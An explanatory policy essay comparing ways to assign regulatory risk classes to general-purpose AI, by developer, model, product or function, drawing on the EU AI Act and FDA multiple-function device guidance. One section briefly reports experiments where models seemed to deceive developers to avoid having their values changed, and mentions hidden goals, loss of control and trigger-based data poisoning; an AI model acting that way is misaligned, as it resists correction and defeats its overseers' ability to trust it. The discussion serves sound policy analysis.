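# Classifying general-purpose AI models by function rather than as whole systems

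## What does it mean to classify a model by function?

Classification by function is an approach to overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) that gives each distinct purpose of an AI product its own risk class, a legal or policy category that decides which duties apply. The main alternative assigns one class to the whole product. The two approaches gave the same result when developers built each program for one job. They give different results for products like ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service, which more than a billion people now use. *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses, and people also use it for coding, analysis and pictures.

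Three people might use the same chatbot. A patient asks whether she should see a doctor about the tightness in her chest. A programmer pastes in the code of a login page that rejects valid passwords and asks for a fix. A campaigner asks for a text message urging people to vote for his candidate, in a dozen versions, each for a different kind of voter.

All three are ordinary customers. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) and found that 25% use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Campaign staff mostly use the same general products as other people. The American Association of Political Consultants polled 213 of its members in March 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) and found that 74% use ChatGPT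 and only 9% use a tool custom-built for politics. Members' most valuable uses include writing copy for emails and texts and coding campaign tools, so the campaigner and the programmer may well be the same person.

### Weights, model and system

To train a modern AI model, a developer has a computer process huge amounts of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs improve. Those numbers are the weights, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. The weights alone are no use to the patient, who needs a text box. Behind it, the company has added instructions, search tools and safeguards. The weights and all these additions together make up the system, or in everyday terms the product.

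Lawyers and engineers have not agreed on where a model ends and a system begins. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear, consistent definition of either term. They propose drawing the line at training. Under their proposal, a model is the trained numbers plus the architecture, the specification for computing an output from them. A system is one or more models, an interface that takes in requests and returns answers, and the configuration that connects these to any other components. An AI agent, a product that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, therefore counts as a system. The European Commission reaches the same view because an agent usually has an interface.

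On this definition, much of what a company can change quickly is outside the model. This includes the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), any library of documents that the product searches before it answers, and the temperature setting, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. An adapter, a small block of extra trained numbers that a developer attaches to frozen weights, is inside the model. Filters are harder to classify because a safeguard classifier, a program that screens requests or answers and blocks or redirects those in restricted areas, often has trained numbers of its own. Sun and colleagues rate such filters a "maybe" when they sort the parts one by one, but treat them as part of the system when they discuss EU law.

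The line between model and system matters because an edit to the system prompt changes one product, while an edit to the weights changes every product that runs on them. Companies use the two terms loosely. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and "System Cards" from GPT-4 onward, whereas Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filtering in the product.

Sun and colleagues discuss two cases that show why classifying by function can matter. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chat app, of producing obscene material. It attributed the fault to them rather than to the underlying model because it found that the parts they had added drew out the behaviour. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority barred ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used in training. Service resumed after OpenAI added disclosures to the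 product, but the disclosures did not change the weights, where the personal data may still have been embedded.

A model is general-purpose if it can competently do many distinct tasks and developers can build it into many products, a definition close to the wording EU lawmakers chose. Older models were much narrower. A Brookings commentary, *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI* (2024), uses the example of a model that helps a bank decide on loans by predicting from fixed inputs whether an applicant will repay. An auditor can tell from that model's design what it is used for, but can't do the same for a general-purpose model, even within a single hiring decision. The employer might use it to screen applications or summarise interview notes, the applicant to write the cover letter, and the applicant's former boss to write the reference.

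### Function, capability, intended purpose and actual use

A function is a distinct purpose that a product serves, such as diagnosis or coding. *Multiple Function Device Products*, from the FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, uses nearly the same words. A capability is what a model is able to do, whatever the purpose. Functions and capabilities do not match one to one. To repair a login page, a model has to know how login pages fail, and that knowledge also helps someone who wants to break into one. Diagnosis draws on several capabilities, including interpreting a patient's description of their symptoms and recalling the medical literature.

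Sun and colleagues leave tasks out of their definition of a model for a related reason. What a product does for its users may come from the model and other components working together, so a function often belongs to the whole system. The phrase "classifying a model by function" is therefore slightly awkward, because a model has capabilities and acquires functions when somebody puts it into a product and somebody else uses it.

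Functions can also be divided more or less finely, so "campaigning" could be one function or several. When the newsletter Anchor Change surveyed 68 campaign professionals in May 2026, 59% were using AI for drafting and 18% for chatbots or automated replies to voters. Staff see a draft before it reaches a voter, but they may not see an automated reply. A regulator who cared about that difference would want to put these two campaign uses in separate classes.

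Intended purpose is the use a maker states or shows that it has in mind. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, bases it on the provider's instructions, sales material and statements, and technical documentation. US medical device law allows more kinds of evidence. *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, relies on the maker's "objective intent", which regulators may infer from advertising, the article's design or the circumstances of its distribution. Those circumstances can include people using the article, with the maker's knowledge, for a purpose the maker never advertised.

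Actual use is what people do with a model, and it can differ greatly from the declared purpose. Suppose the company behind the chat window states in its terms that the product offers general information and is no substitute for a doctor. The patient asks about her chest anyway, just as a quarter of American adults now ask chatbots about their symptoms. The model can answer and the product does, although the declared purpose excludes it. EU law calls some of this "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. It is debatable whether a worried person who asks a chatbot about her chest is misusing it.

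Declared purposes also change. In July 2026, OpenAI opened a dedicated space inside ChatGPT where users can share medical records, as CBS News reported in *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* The company itself thus began to divide one product by function.

### What a risk class does

A risk class turns a judgement about possible harm into a set of duties. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and by that definition the three users' requests carry different risks. A wrong answer about chest pain could kill the person who asked. A bad repair to a login page could expose every account behind it, although the programmer can test the code before anyone relies on it. A misleading campaign message may do little to any one reader, but it may reach thousands of people who never chose to consult a chatbot.

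Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, examined EU food safety rules and Australian financial supervision and concluded that scholars and officials disagree on what makes regulation "risk-based". The label covers regimes that use risk analysis and categories to inform their decisions. The best-known categories for AI are the EU's four tiers of unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. A system's tier depends on its intended use and potential harm (*Beyond Tools and Persons*, 2026).

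A class determines who has which duties. It may require a developer to test before release, keep technical documentation, register the product, or wait for a regulator's approval. It may require the developer or a business customer to give access only to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. A low class may impose no duties. EU law divides these duties between the provider, which puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. Someone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer, so the patient has no deployer's duties, while the programmer's employer and the campaign could have some.

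*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) endorses the idea behind classification, that obligations should be proportionate to risk, and describes thresholds as a standard way to decide whom a rule covers. A threshold has to track the danger and be measurable by officials. Much of the disagreement over what a class should apply to arises because it is hard to do both.

### Four things a class can attach to

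A class can attach to the developer, the model, the product or the function.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating the developer. Their sample statute would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They point out that some dangers don't come from any particular model, as when a company fails to vet its staff or lets a foreign government steal its methods. In their view, AI developers resemble banks, which US law regulates largely as firms because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. By contrast, US law regulates drugs one by one, because a company rarely does anything that makes a pill riskier after it leaves the factory. Some US law already places duties on AI developers. According to *Responsible Innovation at the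 Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, three states have statutes on frontier safety frameworks, which are leading developers' plans for managing severe risks.

Lawmakers have more often classified whole models. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its drafters later added a minimum training cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that the compute threshold is already a poor guide to ability. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini, which work through a problem before they answer and do better with more computing power at that stage. o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold, yet it outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial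 Intelligence* (2025) adds that if developers learn to keep adjusting weights after release, "the model" will no longer be a fixed thing that anyone can classify.

Product classes work well when one product does one job. A diagnostic app and a coding assistant could run on identical weights and still receive different classes, based on what their makers sell them for. A chat window is harder to classify because all three users share the same product.

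The closest thing to a function class in recent American proposals is regulation by use. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and larger business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions materially affecting a consumer's access to, for example, insurance, healthcare or a job. Under the bill, a company using a model for hiring could have had heavy duties that a games studio using the same model did not.

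| The class attaches to | Example of a trigger | What it means for the three users |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | More than $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development | The same company-wide duties stand behind all three. If a small firm built the model and the chat window, none may apply. |
| Model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | All three share one class with everyone who uses any other product built on the same weights. |
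| Product | What the maker offers the chat window for | All three share one class. A separate medical app on the same model could have a stricter one. |
| Function | Diagnosis, code repair, political persuasion | Each can have a different class. The patient's question might call for clinical testing, the programmer's for security safeguards and the campaigner's for disclosure to voters. |

Only a function class lets the law treat the patient, the programmer and the campaigner differently when they use the same chat window. It is also the most demanding option for the company, which has to know which function it is serving from one message to the next and be able to test or restrict that function without changing the others. The degree to which it can do this is called the separability of the functions. This leaves open whether the three uses should have three classes, and whether they can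 in practice.

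## What are the arguments for and against classifying by function?

The case for giving the patient, the programmer and the campaigner separate risk classes rests on four premises:

1. Risk differs more between functions than between models.
2. Duties should follow risk.
3. Regulators can tell functions apart.
4. Regulators can impose duties on one function without disturbing the rest.

People who oppose function classes usually reject at least one of the assumptions behind them. Those who think the worst dangers come from the model itself argue that function classes regulate the wrong thing. Those who doubt that anyone can separate a health question from ordinary conversation argue that the classes can't be applied in practice.

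Most of the evidence on whether regulators can tell functions apart comes from law, because medical device regulators, EU lawmakers and the officials who write export control lists have all had to draw such lines. Whether duties on one function leave the others unaffected is mainly a technical question. It depends on whether the functions can be separated, and there is some evidence that abilities overlap inside a model. Comparing the risks of functions with the risks of models requires both tests of what models can do and records of what went wrong when people used them. So far, writers in this debate have mostly argued the point from examples.

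Whether duties should follow risk is a question of principle that evidence cannot settle. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* defends the principle on practical grounds, arguing that disproportionate duties hold back innovation and leave organisations without the resources to comply. The principle is hard to apply because someone has to judge how large each risk is. Fry points out that regulators often face uncertainty rather than risk, and criticises risk tiers for reproducing the priorities of those who already hold power. Comparing one missed heart attack with a thousand misled voters requires a judgement about what matters, and a health ministry and an election commission might well judge differently.

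### Regulating uses

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that an AI system's risks depend on how it is used. Narrow AI systems for lending, tenant screening and hiring all help someone make a decision about a person, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency, and one set of rules can cover them. A general-purpose model can do the same jobs, but it can also write children's stories, which raises questions about age-appropriate material. It can draft legal documents, where it may invent facts or expose a client's secrets, and write code that may have security holes.

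The uses of a general-purpose AI model have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. A rule for the whole model can therefore be based on little else. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

Supporters of classifying by function also argue that regulators can test a function more meaningfully than a model. An evaluator can check a loan model by holding back past loans with known outcomes and counting how often the model predicts them correctly. The task is clear, the range of inputs is limited, and a second evaluator can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task to check, and its behaviour changes with the instructions and extra training that each business adds. In their view, testing the model without those additions reveals little about how a conversation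 with a patient will go.

A rule that targets a technology also gives companies a reason to switch to a different one. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU law on genetically modified crops, which covered plants that breeders had altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be at least as risky.

Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, drew a more radical conclusion from the same diversity of uses. He argued that developers who sell models for hiring, medicine and other high-risk work should hand over the model itself, so that the business deploying it can test it inside the finished product and take full responsibility. He admitted that his plan would not reduce the misuse of freely circulating models and would probably make it slightly worse.

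Companies and investors, often with an interest in the outcome, have also argued for regulating how models are used rather than how they are developed. Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral AI objected to EU plans to regulate models like his company's. Willison (2023) quotes him as saying "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" and comparing models to the C programming language, which governments don't regulate although people write malware in it. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, warns that rules on development would make it harder for small companies to compete. Willison (2024) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai, who compared model developers to the makers of web browsers and calculators, who can't prevent every harmful use of their products. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Howard also warned that if models do become dangerously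 powerful, restricting who may develop them could leave a few organisations with overwhelming control.

The comparison with C is weaker than it looks because a programming language doesn't write the malware, whereas a model may write it on request and an agent may also run it. But rules on use have clear political appeal. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would stop US states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026).

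Rules about how AI is used can apply very broadly, though. Texas's HB 1709 defined a regulated decision so loosely that, in Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a small business might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the ad. Ball raised the same worry in 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, shortly after OpenAI showed ChatGPT guessing a researcher's mood through a phone camera. The EU AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, so Ball asked whether ChatGPT had become unlawful in European schools.

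Ball's preferred answer at the time was to regulate conduct. He argued that fraud is fraud whatever tool the fraudster uses, so lawmakers should update existing law where it falls short rather than regulate the tool. That would cover the campaigner who lies to voters about polling dates, but the law would mostly act after the harm was done. Ramakrishnan, who wrote with Ball a year later, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that lawsuits are an inadequate way to govern the most advanced AI and in some respects "actively perverse". He wants public institutions or neutral experts to have the power to investigate developers before anything goes wrong.

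### Regulating models

The main argument for regulating the model is that one repair can reach every product built on it. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) note in *Mapping AI Policy* that applications can inherit the model's weaknesses, such as a security flaw or a tendency to reveal training data when tricked. If the developer fixes the flaw, a medical app, a coding assistant and a campaign tool that use the model can all benefit. Regulators who examine the three products separately must find the same flaw three times, and the product makers may not be able to fix it.

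Curl and Rozenshtein also acknowledge that intervening early in the chain is blunt, because a model uses the same ability to write phishing emails and honest marketing copy. Intervening later is more precise, but it requires monitoring what people do, and the businesses best placed to do that may lack the money or the motive. They suggest acting early against harms that anyone can recognise without context, such as sexual images of children, and later against harms that depend on context, such as a false story that might be satire. By that test, the programmer and the campaigner both belong in the second group. For example, a request to find the weakness in a login page looks much the same whether it comes from the page's owner or an intruder.

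Supporters of model rules reply that regulators will never finish listing the contexts in which a model might be used. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, accepts that regulation by use made sense when developers built nearly every AI system for one narrow job. But it argues that general-purpose models bring misuse across many fields at once, very fast progress and possibly systems that evade control. It proposes a central regulator with tiers based on indicators of capability. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, made a similar argument in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca. He said that people would use the same model in health care one day and space exploration the next, and that regulating uses one at a time would be a losing game of "whac-a-mole", at least for the more extreme risks.

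However, rules for whole models need a way to decide which models they cover, and nobody has found a good one. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing definitions of "frontier AI", based on ability relative to other models, dangerous capabilities or training compute. Wang and colleagues object that a compute threshold could miss a low-compute misinformation bot and catch a harmless climate model. A law could instead cover models with dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that this would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

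Wang and colleagues still leave room for technical rules as a last resort, when rules about uses are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. Their examples include filters that stop image generators from making sexual pictures of real people, and they think help with biological weapons may call for similar treatment. This is a substantial concession, since it means even the leading advocates of use rules don't expect them to cover everything.

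### Regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative, which covers any company that spends heavily on advanced AI, avoids some of these disputes over definitions. If a rule applies to models, lawyers have to decide when an adjusted model becomes a new one that needs fresh disclosures. A rule that applies to developers could have the company report at regular intervals on whatever it is training, storing or offering, without anyone having to decide which models are new. A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but bank regulators and bankruptcy courts already have ways to treat related firms as one.

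Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a spending threshold will miss dangerous abilities if they spread to small companies, and write that "we do not have any very good answer" to this problem. A company-wide duty also doesn't settle the choice between the patient and the campaigner. It can require the developer to manage risks competently, but it can't determine how much clinical testing a symptom checker needs. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that it can, and they expect some rules on uses to remain.

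### Limiting a model to stated purposes

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, propose extending purpose limitation, a principle of EU data protection law, to AI models. Under this principle, an organisation that collects personal data must state why and generally may not use it for an incompatible purpose. Under their proposal, anyone could train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected.

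They illustrate the problem with an imagined university hospital. Researchers record psychiatric patients who volunteer and train a model to detect depression from a person's voice. They anonymise everything properly, so data protection law no longer restricts what they do with the finished model. An insurance company buys it and runs it on calls to its hotline. The law applies again once the insurer analyses a particular caller, but callers who want insurance will feel they have to consent. The insurer could also include the depression estimate in a larger risk formula, so that it never appears as a result anyone could challenge.

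A function class would place duties on the insurer when it used the model this way. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to act sooner, because they regard possession of such a model as a form of power over everyone whose voice it could analyse. Their scheme has several steps:

- Whoever trains or reuses a model checks that its purpose matches the purpose of the data.
- They assess what else people could do with it, including uses they never intended.
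- If any of those uses is high-risk, they register the model with a public authority.
- Before they publish the weights of a registered model, the authority decides whether they may. It can instead require hosted access, where the developer keeps the weights and others send requests to it.

The scheme fits the depression detector much better than it fits a chatbot. A general-purpose model learns from text that many people wrote for many different reasons, so its training data gives it no single purpose. Read strictly, the rule might forbid most such models, but it would forbid almost nothing if a developer could declare "general assistance" as the purpose. Registration would still carry over, since nearly every capable general-purpose model allows some high-risk reuse. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier expect exceptionally large models and powerful open ones to qualify.

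### Risks that belong to no function

Some dangers are not tied to any particular function, which is a problem for the premise that risk differs more between functions than between models. Five such dangers come up repeatedly.

An AI system might act against its operators' wishes in a way they can't stop. The danger of this loss of control doesn't depend on whether the operators had set the system to work on medicine or marketing.

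A model might acquire goals in training that its developer didn't intend, and hide them. Ball and Ramakrishnan cited early experiments in which models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid having their values changed, and noted that researchers disagree about how well such experiments predict ordinary behaviour. Users would have trouble noticing this kind of deception and might be its victims. The damage could also spread if the company used the model to build its next one or to monitor its own security.

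Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's filters, instructions or account checks, so all restrictions on individual functions disappear. The paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats possible theft as one reason for governments to use compute thresholds, which apply to a model regardless of how it is used.

A single error in a general-purpose model can affect all its uses. Suppose an update makes a model too eager to agree with people. A patient hears that her chest pain is probably nothing, a programmer hears that his broken fix works, and a campaigner gets help polishing a false claim. Attackers could cause a similar problem by planting text in the training data that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger.

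One argument against classifying by function is that a harmful task can consist of steps that look harmless on their own. An agent told to break into a company might list the company's software, write a script to test a login page and draft a friendly email to staff. A reviewer who saw only one of these steps could mistake it for market research, quality control or office correspondence.

These dangers weaken the premise to different degrees. Function classes can do almost nothing about stolen weights or hidden goals, because only the developer can prevent them, and it has to act before any function exists. The over-agreeable update is a milder problem because separate tests of diagnosis, coding and persuasion would reveal it, although testing the model once would take less work. Whether function classes would catch the agent's break-in depends largely on the unit that a regulator classifies.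 A class for the whole task would catch it, if someone could see the whole task.

Classifying whole models also misses some dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models: a highly capable autonomous model that has no secret biological knowledge, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might deserve a modest class separately, but using them together creates the serious risk.

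How much this matters depends on how likely the worst outcomes are. Wang and colleagues point out that there is little or no history from which to estimate the probability of such catastrophes. Someone who thinks them remote can accept that functions differ more than models do, since the everyday harms from diagnosis and coding are unlike each other, but someone who gives them even a modest chance may conclude that the differences between functions are small by comparison.

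### A base layer under the function classes

Supporters of function classes have a good reply, which is to stop treating the choice as exclusive. A regulator can put a base layer of duties on the model or its developer and add function classes on top. In symbols, the risk of using model *m* for function *f* is roughly

risk(*m*, *f*) = base(*m*) + extra(*m*, *f*)

where the base term covers dangers such as theft and hidden goals, and the extra term covers what can go wrong in diagnosis, coding or persuasion. The developer deals with the base once, and each function then needs duties only for its own extra risk. The claim about functions becomes more modest too, because it now concerns only the second term.

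*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, recommends this kind of arrangement, with rules on the most advanced systems "complementing regulations on AI use cases". Those rules would include a duty on companies to prevent model theft. The EU AI Act already has separate duties for general-purpose models and for systems in high-risk uses. The arrangement also suits what Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, considers the hard question in AI policy, which is where the risk attaches. The risk of theft attaches to whoever holds the weights, while the risk of a wrong diagnosis attaches mostly to the product that gave it.

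A base layer doesn't remove the difficulties of model rules. Somebody still has to decide which models need one, and base duties can't end at release because, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) argues, nobody can test a model with tools that don't exist yet. The two terms in the sum above also aren't quite independent. The knowledge needed to repair a login page also helps an intruder, so progress in coding can raise the base risk for every function.

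### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of rule matters. Suppose each function's risk score is the likelihood of harm from a mistake, rated from 1 to 5, multiplied by the severity of that harm, also rated from 1 to 5. Diagnosis scores 3 × 5 = 15, code repair 2 × 3 = 6 and campaign persuasion 3 × 3 = 9. Assume the company must do one week of safety work a year for each point.

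| Rule | Diagnosis | Code repair | Persuasion | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model takes the highest class | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| Each function takes its own class | 15 | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| Whole model takes the average | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The highest-class rule requires the company to do 15 more weeks of work than the risks warrant, nine of them on code repair. Averaging requires the same total work as function classes but distributes it badly, giving diagnosis two-thirds of the work it needs and code repair four weeks too many.

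The rules also give the company different incentives. Under the highest-class rule, the company could block medical questions, which would lower the class of the remaining two functions to 9 and cut the total from 45 weeks to 18. The patient would lose the service even if, on balance, it helped people like her. Under the average rule, the company could add a trivial function, such as recipe suggestions, with a score of 2. The average would fall from 10 to 8, and diagnosis would get less safety work despite being no safer. Under function classes, neither change would reduce the work required for the other functions.

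Classifying by function depends on recognising the function. If the company's software mistakes one health question in ten for small talk and handles it under a class of 2 instead of 15, those patients get very little of the protection the law was meant to provide. The highest-class rule avoids this problem because it applies whatever a message is for, and a regulator who distrusts the software might think the extra 15 weeks worthwhile.

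The scores are open to argument, as Fry's criticism would suggest. They are rankings, so a severity of 4 isn't twice as bad as a 2. If an election commission raised the severity of persuasion from 3 to 5, persuasion's score would rise to 15. Function classes would then take 36 weeks and save nine weeks over the highest-class rule instead of 15.

A base layer of work to protect the weights and retest the model after each update adds four weeks. If the developer does this work once, function classes with the original scores take 34 weeks. If three regulators each require the developer to repeat it for their own function, the total is 42 weeks, only three fewer than under the highest-class rule.

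## How does US medical device law treat a product with several functions?

In 2016 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate some medical products one function at a time. For example, a clinic's program might schedule appointments, store patients' records and warn a nurse about an abnormal heart rhythm. Medical device law is meant to control only functions like the warning.

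Under US law, a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. The FDA puts each device in Class I, II or III, and higher classes face more controls. The 21st Century Cures Act, signed in December 2016, removed several kinds of software function from the definition of a device. The FDA explained in a 2020 webinar that these cover administrative support, general wellness, electronic patient records, storing and transferring data, and some decision support for clinicians.

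The Act also added section 520(o)(2) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, for products that combine a device function with software that isn't a device. The FDA cannot regulate the non-device software as a device just because they share a product. But when it judges whether the device function is safe and effective, it may assess how the other software affects that function. So the clinic's diary stays unregulated, but if a fault in the diary could freeze the heart-rhythm warning, the FDA can consider that risk when it reviews the warning. The agency can also bring an excluded function back under regulation if it finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

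The FDA explained how it would treat products with several functions in *Multiple Function Device Products*, which it drafted in 2018 and finalised in July 2020. The guidance is not binding, and makers can use another method that satisfies the law. Congress had written only about software, but the FDA applied the same approach to hardware. The guidance's example is a stomach balloon that needs FDA approval and comes with a guidewire that doesn't.

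### Counting functions

The FDA defines a function as a distinct purpose of a product, which can be the whole intended use or only part of it. A product intended to analyse data has one function, and one intended to store, transfer and analyse data has three. If the data are heart recordings, the analysis may be a device function while the storage and transfer are not.

The number of functions depends on the product's purposes, however engineers have organised the software, so there would still be three functions here if they all ran on the same code. This suits a chatbot, which can have a diagnosis function without separate software for diagnosis. The definition leaves open how finely to divide purposes, so diagnosis, like campaigning, could be one function or several.

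### The method

The maker chooses the function for which it wants the FDA's permission, and the agency calls this the "device function-under-review". Any function in the product that the FDA isn't reviewing is an "other function". These include software that isn't a device, low-risk devices that are exempt from review, and devices for which the FDA has decided not to enforce its rules. Suppose a product analyses readings and displays trends, and the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules on the trend display. If the maker seeks clearance for the analysis, the FDA will review the analysis and look at the trend display only as far as it could harm the analysis. Its decision will apply only to the analysis.

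For each other function, the maker answers two questions:

1. Does it affect the safety or effectiveness of the function under review?
2. If it does, could the effect increase risk or make that function perform worse?

To help determine whether another function affects the one under review, the FDA lists things the two might share. The other function might supply data for a critical calculation or produce results that the reviewed function relies on. The two might use the same code or appear on the same screen. The other function might write to the memory where the reviewed function keeps its code or data, or slow it down by competing for the processor. Sharing doesn't always mean there is an effect. Every phone app shares a computing platform with other apps, and the platform may or may not matter to the app's safety.

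An effect is harmful if it creates a new hazard, makes an existing one more severe, interferes with a safeguard or stops the reviewed function from performing as specified. For cybersecurity, the FDA wants makers to assume that someone may damage the reviewed function through the other one, maliciously or by accident.

The answers determine how much paperwork the FDA sees. If there is no effect, the maker records its reasoning in its own quality files, where FDA inspectors can read it, and sends the agency nothing about the other function except what users need to know on the label. If there could be harm, the application has to include:

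- a description of the other function and how it affects the reviewed one
- design documents that show where the two interact
- a hazard analysis, with the steps taken to reduce each risk
- specifications for anything the reviewed function needs from the other function
- performance tests that take the other function's effects into account.

The maker has to provide this evidence for a helpful effect only if it wants to advertise that effect on the label. The maker also has to confirm that a failure of the helpful function will not make the reviewed function worse.

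The FDA intends to state in its public summary that it assessed the other functions only to this limited extent. An approved product can therefore contain features that the FDA has not fully examined.

The maker's duties continue after approval. If it changes the other function, it must assess again whether the change could significantly affect the reviewed function, and it may need to submit a new application if the effect is harmful. It must also report a patient's death or serious injury when the information reasonably suggests that the device may have caused it, even if the maker can't tell which function was responsible.

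### Two of the FDA's examples

The FDA works through several imaginary products in an appendix. One is a phone app that detects skin cancer from photos of moles. The FDA reviews the detection function and treats the phone's camera and computing platform as other functions. The app depends on both, and a poor camera could lead to a wrong diagnosis. The maker therefore has to submit tests showing that the built-in camera takes good enough pictures and that the phone has adequate computing resources, including screen size and resolution. The FDA doesn't evaluate the phone itself, but it evaluates how well the app works on it. The app's maker isn't responsible for testing the phone's electrical safety.

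Another example is a cosmetic device that delivers energy to the body, with an optional phone app that sends treatment records to online storage for a doctor to read later. The app can't transmit anything while the device is delivering energy. The FDA therefore finds that the app has no effect on the device, and the maker submits nothing about the app. Although the two functions belong to one product and exchange data, this restriction keeps a fault in one from reaching the other.

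### When functions can't be separated

The FDA recommends that makers separate the reviewed function from the others "to the extent possible", for example by partitioning code and data. Greater separation makes it easier to review one function by itself and harder for an attacker to get from one to another. The FDA advises makers to plan for this separation early in the design.

When a maker can't separate the functions, it should explain in the hazard analysis how they depend on each other and add controls to limit the harm. The FDA does not rule out a product for this dependence alone. This rule is sensible for ordinary software, where engineers can usually trace which parts of a program use which others. It is harder to follow when the functions share a large set of trained parameters, because the design documents don't show where one function ends and the next begins.

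### An app and a chatbot

Suppose the same patient with tightness in her chest might use either of two products, and the maker of each openly offers diagnosis. Both products then clearly have a device function.

The first product is a diagnostic app. A conventional program estimates the user's risk of a heart attack from her age, blood pressure and a fixed list of symptoms. The app uses a language model only to read her description of how she feels and tick the matching symptoms on the list.

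The second is a chatbot that offers both diagnosis and small talk. One set of weights produces every answer.

| FDA check | Diagnostic app with a language model module | Chatbot with shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Does the other function supply data that the diagnosis needs? | Yes, the list of symptoms | Yes, when earlier small talk is part of the conversation that the model processes before it answers |
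| Do they share code or data? | Only the completed list | Yes, all the weights |
| Can the other function alter the code or data behind the diagnosis? | No, if the model can only fill in the list | Not during a chat, but retraining for better small talk changes the weights used for diagnosis |
| Do they share a screen? | Only if the model also words the result | Yes, a single text box |
| Can one delay the other? | Yes, if the model is slow or offline | Yes, if both wait for the same computers |

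The app looks like another of the FDA's examples, a product that diagnoses brain injury partly from an electronic questionnaire. The FDA counts the questionnaire as an "other function" although the diagnosis depends on it. It expects the maker to limit inaccurate answers and to show that the software can detect them. The app's maker could do the same by letting the patient correct the list, rejecting impossible entries and switching to an ordinary questionnaire if the model fails. The maker could also test the model on descriptions whose correct lists it knows, count the mistakes and see how many change the final risk estimate. It can repeat the test when the model's developer releases a new version. Filling in the list could also be seen as part of the diagnosis, which would put it directly under review, but the maker would need much the same evidence.

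The chatbot fails nearly every check for being separate, so the question is whether the small talk could make the diagnosis worse. Experimental evidence suggests it could. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to give warmer answers and tested them on tasks where mistakes could be dangerous. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the mistakes included problematic medical advice. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, particularly when the user sounded sad.

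Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They found that models became less reliable even when the extra training had a neutral tone, and they attribute this to a mismatch between the training conversations and the test tasks. When they trained models on material suited to the task and let the tone adapt, both empathy and reliability on the task improved.

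The two papers agree that extra training for one purpose can make a model worse at another, which is the important point for the FDA. If Shi and colleagues are right, the problem isn't limited to training for friendliness, and retraining the chatbot to tell better jokes or write better code might also affect its diagnoses. Their results are encouraging for controls, though, because they suggest that a maker can avoid the damage by choosing the training material carefully.

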